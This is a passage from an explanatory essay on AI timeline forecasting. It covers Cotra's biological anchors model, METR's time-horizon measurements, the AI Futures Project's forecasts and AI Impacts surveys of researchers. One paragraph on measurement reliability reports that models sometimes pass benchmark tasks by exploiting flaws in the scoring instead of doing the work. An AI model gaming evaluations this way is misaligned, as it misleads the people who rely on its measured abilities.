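Scans and neuron models are both far behind the hardware, at least for emulations of moderate detail, and the LessWrong post is uncertain which will take longer. Schons expects that people reading his essay today could live to see the first human emulation, within a few decades but not within a few years. The LessWrong post expects AI to match people at intellectual work well before then. It estimates that even with superintelligent help, building the first emulation would take at least six months and more plausibly over a year, because tissue has to soak, neurons in a dish have to mature, and a mouse brain has to be emulated successfully first.

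## From brain estimates to a date: the biological anchors model

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s estimates only the computation needed to run a system as capable as a brain. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train one and in which year somebody could afford it. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), was the leading forecast of transformative AI in the early 2020s. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Annual growth of 3% would become 30%, doubling output in under three years.

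### The cost of training

Cotra estimates training compute by multiplying three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the amount of thinking a person would do in one second, however long the computer takes to do it. Cotra's central estimate is that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, because she judged 2020 neural network designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

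Models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, need more data points. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra thought that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. She estimated that the data required grows with the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as much data. Her median model needs roughly 22 trillion data points.

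The remaining quantity is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to work before it gets feedback on how well it did. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She expected short horizons to be enough for much useful work, such as answering customer-service calls, where the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole lifetimes, such as mastering an unfamiliar skill.

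With a horizon of 32 seconds, the training run requires 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The compute required grows in proportion to the horizon.

### Six anchors

Cotra used six "anchors", each of which ties the training requirement to a different biological quantity, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The table uses rounded medians from her report and from summaries of it by CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, and in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The medians all assume the methods of 2020.

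| Anchor | What training involves | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much learning as a person does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network, with tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with tasks lasting years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network, with tasks lasting hours to days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
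| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network, with tasks lasting weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems have done since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain has performed by the age of about thirty, or 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. So if 10¹⁵ is the right figure for the brain, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. But Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s puts a lifetime between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range is more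 than GPT-4 used.

GPT-4 doesn't refute the anchor, because the anchor's median is 10²⁸, about 500 times what GPT-4 used. Cotra raised the figure from 10²⁴ because she expected artificial learning to be much less efficient than a child's, and because very low requirements already looked unlikely in 2020. The size of that adjustment is open to question. She estimated that human engineering was 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, however much machine learning had improved in between.

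The computation in one human lifetime may also be the wrong quantity to count. Commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) disagreed about whether a newborn's brain is more like an untrained network or one that evolution has already trained. If evolution did most of the training, a lifetime's total leaves out most of the computation. The other side replied that the genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's synapses, so nearly all of that information must come from experience.

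### When somebody could afford it

Three trends determine when a training run becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She assumed better algorithms would halve the computation required at about the same rate. She also assumed that spending on the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then rise more slowly until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest economy.

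Suppose a developer has $100 billion to spend in 2040. The price of computation halves eight times between 2020 and 2040, so each dollar buys 256 times as much, and the whole budget buys about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Better algorithms also halve the computation needed eight times, which makes the budget equivalent to about 6.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. This is above the median requirement for the short-horizon network and below that for the medium-horizon one. Each anchor is a wide spread of possible requirements around its median, so Cotra's model adds up the probability of all the requirements below 6.6 × 10³². The total is the chance that a transformative training run is affordable by 2040. Repeating this for every year gives the forecast.

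The first version gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports.

### Cotra's revision

Two years later Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because that would soon lead to models with the remaining abilities. For example, if people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI that sped up the field tenfold would shorten that to one year.

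This also made long horizons less likely. Cotra had worried that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would require a great many long practice tasks. She had seen little evidence that such training was getting cheaper. But an AI that writes code for other AI systems might not need this ability, since it can learn from enormous amounts of existing code.

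She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. She now expected investment and help from AI itself to speed up progress in hardware and algorithms. Deep learning had also gone two more years without stalling.

A 2022 result known as Chinchilla pushed the other way. It suggested that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's parameters, instead of to their 0.8 power. At one commenter's ratio of about 30 words or word-fragments per parameter, Cotra's median model would need about 9 × 10¹⁵ words or fragments, some 400 times her original figure. Other commenters thought the result should bring the date forward, because it showed developers how to get better performance from the same computation. Both inferences are valid, because a model fixed at the size of a brain needs more data, but developers can reach a fixed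 level of performance with a smaller model. The disagreement exposes a weakness in the method, which takes the brain's size as given even when engineers find that another size works better.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a broader version of this complaint in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. In his view, what matters is knowing how to build AI, just as it was with the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could in 1920. He expected AI to arrive through a similar change in know-how, which no trend in "algorithmic progress" would capture. He also pointed out that earlier forecasters had expected AI once a computer matched one brain, whereas Cotra's approach called for something like ten trillion times as much computation.

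Karnofsky, whose foundation had commissioned the report, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report explicitly doesn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the model as a way to set limits on the date. He argues that if developers can eventually afford as much computation as evolution used, even a crude search for intelligence has a good chance of working, and a cleverer design would only bring the date forward.

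Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer. He argued that if a faster route will predictably turn up, the estimate is predictably too late, and nobody should centre a forecast on it. He is right that the estimate shouldn't be used as the median. A limit on how late AI will come is good evidence that it is likely this century, but it doesn't help us choose between 2030 and 2050. The limit also assumes that enough computation would make transformative AI possible, and Cotra herself gave a 10% chance that this is wrong.

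Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that events have favoured each side on a different point. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The nearest candidate is the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they use more computation to answer a question, but the retrospective treats this as too small to count. However, forecasters' dates have moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's dates were too late.

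### How the inputs fared

The retrospective attributes the late date mainly to an underestimate of growth in effective compute. Cotra's model, and the successor that Davidson published in 2023, assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to figures from the research institute Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold. Training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, where the models had implied about 2.8-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the underestimate. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, although neither model allowed for longer training runs.

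*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* is more critical of the hardware figures. Cotra's assumptions imply 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, while Epoch's data on the best chips give about 6 × 10¹⁸ at full speed. Training runs reach perhaps a third of full speed, so her figure was still too low by a factor of five, which is consistent with her own correction in 2022. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that error moves the date by little more than a year. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds.

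Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mostly from one study. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best of 2012. The last needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved every 16 months, or progress was 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't aim at it as directly as at a narrow benchmark. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went the wrong way, because later work found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which the obvious improvements soon ran out. She had also written that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist cited that remark when he argued that she had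 put her effort in the wrong place.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, depending on which ability the researchers hold fixed and how they treat improvements in training data. The high end is hard to reconcile with Cotra's anchors. If algorithms had improved sixtyfold a year since GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the largest training runs of mid-2026 would be equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the median for the long-horizon network, yet the world economy is not growing ten times as fast. Either sixtyfold progress doesn't apply to the largest models, or most of the anchors are too low.

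Cotra's model used a wide range for the training requirement but single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the final forecast therefore leaves out uncertainty about those three inputs. Using ranges for them would have raised the probability of early dates. The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date forecasters in 2026 typically expect.

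The retrospective says that correcting the growth rates moves Davidson's model to 2030. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which did the recalculation, attributes only part of the shift to the growth rates. The faster growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A second change alone moves it to 2032, and the two together move it to late 2028. After allowing for growth to slow as money runs short, Crox gives a mean date of 2030.

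The second change lowers the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 methods. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, the training requirements for 1% and full automation are six orders of magnitude apart, so Crox worked upwards from the 10²⁷ FLOP he attributed to those systems. He concedes that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with data. This is the larger of the two changes, and it rests on a judgement about what AI could already do, which better trend data could not have provided in 2020.

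The growth rates still strongly affect when Cotra's anchors come within reach. The table starts from GPT-3 in mid-2020 and holds each rate constant. Cotra's own dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected spending growth to slow after 2025.

| Anchor (median FLOP) | Reached at 3.6-fold growth a year | Reached at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (10²⁸) | 2028 | 2024 |
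| Short-horizon network (10³²) | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome (10³³) | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium-horizon network (10³⁴) | 2039 | 2030 |
| Long-horizon network (10³⁷) | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | 2052 | 2037 |

If the faster rate is right, developers have already passed the median for the lifetime anchor without transforming the economy, and within a few years they will reach the anchors to which Cotra gives most of her weight. They are less likely to reach the levels in the last rows of the table on schedule. Crox expects training compute to keep growing at its present pace only until around 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. He estimates that energy supply could begin to limit training runs at about 10²⁹ actual FLOP, data shortages at 10³⁰, and communication between chips at 10³¹.

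## Extrapolating the growth of AI abilities

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much computation a transformative system would need. Other forecasters avoid that guess by measuring what AI models can already do and extending the trend until it reaches a level that seems high enough to be transformative. The best-known measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit group in Berkeley, California. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

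### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the effect of a very slow attempt. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

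Each model then attempts every task six times. METR plots success against the logarithm of the time the task takes humans and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. On a logistic curve through those two points, the odds of success double each time the task length halves, from even at 16 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 (80%) at 4 hours.

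A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success can differ from one task to another. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

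### The trend so far

The first five estimates below come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the sixth, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the last.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
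| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

In a March 2026 note, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. The trend hardly changed. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and a chart by Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives 129 days.

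The choice of starting year matters much more. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models released since 2019, but 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks matters too, since the previous task set gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024. Changing the tasks was the main reason METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

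In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

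That result fits the earlier trend well. If the horizon was 16 hours in April and doubled every four months, it would have been 38 hours when Astra came out in September. The check is loose, because METR had changed its tasks and the 16 hours was only a lower limit.

### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster who wants a date from this trend has to choose a target task length. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 7 doublings. The table counts from April 2026.

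| Doubling time | Horizon of one work-month | Horizon of one work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | February 2027 (10 months) | January 2028 (21 months) |
| 4 months | June 2027 (14 months) | August 2028 (28 months) |
| 7 months | April 2028 (24 months) | May 2030 (49 months) |

The choice of growth rate and the choice of target task length have about the same effect. Going from the fastest rate to the slowest makes the wait 2.3 times as long, and going from a work-month to a work-year makes it 2.1 times as long. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore be more than a year apart because they chose different target task lengths. Uncertainty about the starting point adds nearly as much. The ends of the confidence interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 and 55 hours, are 2.7 doublings apart, or 11 months at the middle rate.

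Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be automating months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This forecast is within the table's range, but it is about AI research, and METR's data don't show what horizon would be enough to transform the world.

A forecaster can set the threshold for full automation by the share of tasks that are still too long for AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that the lengths of research tasks have a Pareto tail, which means that each doubling of the horizon removes the same proportion of the remaining tasks. Suppose a fifth of all tasks are out of reach and each doubling removes 30% of those that remain. After seven doublings, fewer than 2% of all tasks would still be out of reach. The share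 never reaches zero, so the forecaster still has to decide how small it must be to count as full automation.

### The AI Futures Project

The most detailed forecasts from this kind of trend come from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. To predict when an automated coder will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how long its time horizon would be and how the doubling time will change before then. The group's forecasts have moved back and forth by several years, mostly because of the second estimate.

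Its first forecast was the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The group's chart of time horizons included a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A curve like this can produce early dates almost regardless of the data, because the assumption that doublings get shorter matters more than what AI can do today. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. A horizon of 16 hours then reaches a work-year in 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant four months per doubling, and becomes infinite after 40 months. Starting from one minute instead of 16 hours would delay the work-year by only about a year, compared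 with more than three years at the constant rate.

There is still a reasonable argument for such a curve. A worker who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from a one-hour task to a two-hour one may require learning to plan and to recover from mistakes. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve would have to bend upwards before AI reached that level.

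The evidence is mixed on whether AI time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. METR compared several curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before.

Readers also tested the superexponential curve against new models. In August 2025 the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the curve, which reached 4 hours at the end of the year, and doubted that any model would reach 4 hours by then. None did, but Mythos Preview got there about four months late if Naam's figure, which is at the high end of published estimates, is right.

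By then the group had already changed its model. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, Isshiki (一色) reports that the December 2025 version gave central dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. Isshiki attributes the change to the new model's detailed limits on electricity, data-centre construction and chip supply. In February 2026 the forecasters graded their original scenario and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected. They then put AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

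In November 2026, Eli Lifland and his fellow forecasters returned to predicting 2027. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes their new forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" that could take over AI research completely. Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. An automated coder should arrive no later than a superhuman researcher, since it can do only part of the researcher's job.

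The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

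Lifland says that this acceleration, if real, is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Time horizons, however, are well behind the scenario. According to Naam, it had AI completing tasks that take people months by late 2026, whereas Astra's horizon is about a week, roughly three doublings short. The new forecasts therefore depend more on the belief that AI is already speeding up research than on METR's trend.

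Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some forecasters are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. A central date that moves from 2027 to 2031 and back within two years should carry a wide margin of error.

### How reliable the measurements are

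METR has too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the other 26 times. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as a model released two months earlier, METR's David Rein said the measurement was "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. The November update makes that less likely, since it found a similar rate with longer tasks.

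The 50% threshold also overstates the models' practical ability, because an employer would rarely accept work that is wrong half the time. At 80% reliability, the horizon of Mythos Preview is about a quarter as long, which delays the forecast by two doublings, or eight months at the middle rate. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, but it can't measure 99% reliability without many more very short tasks. If the curve for Mythos Preview kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes.

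Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and change some scores. These changes can greatly affect the measured horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, but reviewers find that three in every eight passes involved cheating. If those attempts count as failures, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is eight hours. If they count as passes, a curve of the same shape gives a horizon of 32 hours. The reviewers' decisions can be difficult. Metavert describes cases in which agents lost credit for aiming for a stated score, even though their instructions told them to.

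### Tidy tasks and real work

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects the premise that human time is a good measure of how difficult a task is for AI. One of METR's tasks is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, which took experts nearly 24 hours on average. Such a task might be easier for a model than one that takes a person five minutes. GPT-5's results support part of this objection. It always passed some tasks close to its horizon and always failed others, but its results on nearly all of them would have been mixed if human time fully determined difficulty. Human time can still track progress as long as tasks that take people longer are harder for AI on average, but it is a weak guide to whether a model can do a particular task.

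Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists many of the differences from real work. Its tasks don't involve other people or agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The people it times also start with no knowledge of the project, like new employees, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code.

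AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of less than four hours, compared with about 40 hours for Astra on METR's tasks. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

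Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. He calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. By one estimate, this could make its tasks look up to ten times longer, which still doesn't explain the whole gap.

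A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at the middle rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. Between March and October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing often on short ones. That would be slow progress for a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised, but fast progress for one whose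 staff can check the work and throw away the failures.

Skills that require judgement, such as choosing a research direction, may improve more slowly than METR's main trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason to expect slower progress is that developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, and this works best when a computer can check the answer.

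### If growth in compute slows

The trend could also slow because developers can't keep increasing training compute at the present rate. Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing on AI and compute.

One version of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, which used to take up a small part of the computation in training, so developers could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If that one-off increase caused the fast growth since 2024, the doubling time should return to about seven months. It hadn't by November 2026, when METR's updated estimate was 3.6 months.

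A broader version concerns money, chips and electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, training compute has accounted for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that time horizons depend only on effective compute and currently double every four months. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise to nearly nine months. If that happened at the start of 2027, the work-year horizon would arrive in mid-2030 instead of August 2028. If growth in training compute instead slowed from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, the work-year horizon would arrive in early 2029.

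The delay could be longer, because researchers also need computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The slowdown would matter much less if compute kept growing until around 2030, as Crox expects, because at a doubling time of three or four months AI would reach the work-year horizon before the slowdown began. The argument therefore matters most to people who already expect slower progress or who set a higher threshold for transformative AI.

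It also matters how much of the recent acceleration came from spending. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, progress will slow when growth in spending slows. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms over the next twelve months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had no confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

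## What experts and forecasting panels predict, and how earlier AI forecasts fared

Lifland and his colleagues, a handful of specialists who have worked on the question together, expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Larger groups of researchers and forecasters give later dates, from about 2030 to 2050 and beyond, depending on who answers and how the question is worded. Their record of forecasting AI is mixed, with large errors in both directions.

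### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who had recently published in leading conferences and journals. The main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts only whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them. AI Impacts calls this capability high-level machine intelligence, but its definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's.

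AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Together, the respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The table also shows their forecasts for when machines will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for 2022 and 2023.

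| Survey | Responses | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Survey respondents in 2016 expected AI to be able to do every task in 45 years, while those in 2024 expected it in 18 years. The forecast changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period.

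Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's points and averages the curves, so these dates are not the answers of a typical respondent. The average curve covers a wide range of dates. In 2023 it showed a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Only about a tenth of the people invited in 2024 replied, down from 15% the year before. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered it differently. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but those who replied may still have held different opinions from those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review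 of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Employees of the leading AI companies also publish less than they used to, so fewer of them are invited, which probably makes the surveys' dates too late.

The 2024 answers were also old by the time they appeared. When the researchers gave them, the best models had a time horizon of at most about an hour on METR's tasks. By September 2026, the longest was about 40 hours. The 2042 date is therefore weak evidence of what the same researchers would predict after seeing the 2026 models.

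Müller and Bostrom surveyed a much smaller group in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, under a less demanding definition, by 2040–2050. The median estimates for superintelligence were a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty, so most respondents thought take-off would probably last years or decades.

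### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The second date in the table should therefore be no later than the first, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. AI Impacts asks different respondents each question, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves, but the two groups' forecasts can't both be right.

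Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the occupations question comes after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and asks respondents to think of a job that machines will be among the last to take over. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, the later dates could be better considered, or they could be too late if people find it easier to imagine obstacles than solutions.

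Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an AI milestone will have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The survey's usual headline figure was a 50% chance by 2047. Combining the answers keeps the choice of question from shifting the forecast by decades, though the answers remain inconsistent. The trend between surveys is more informative than any single date, because the wording has hardly changed and the dates for both questions have become much earlier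 since 2022.

### Forecasting panels

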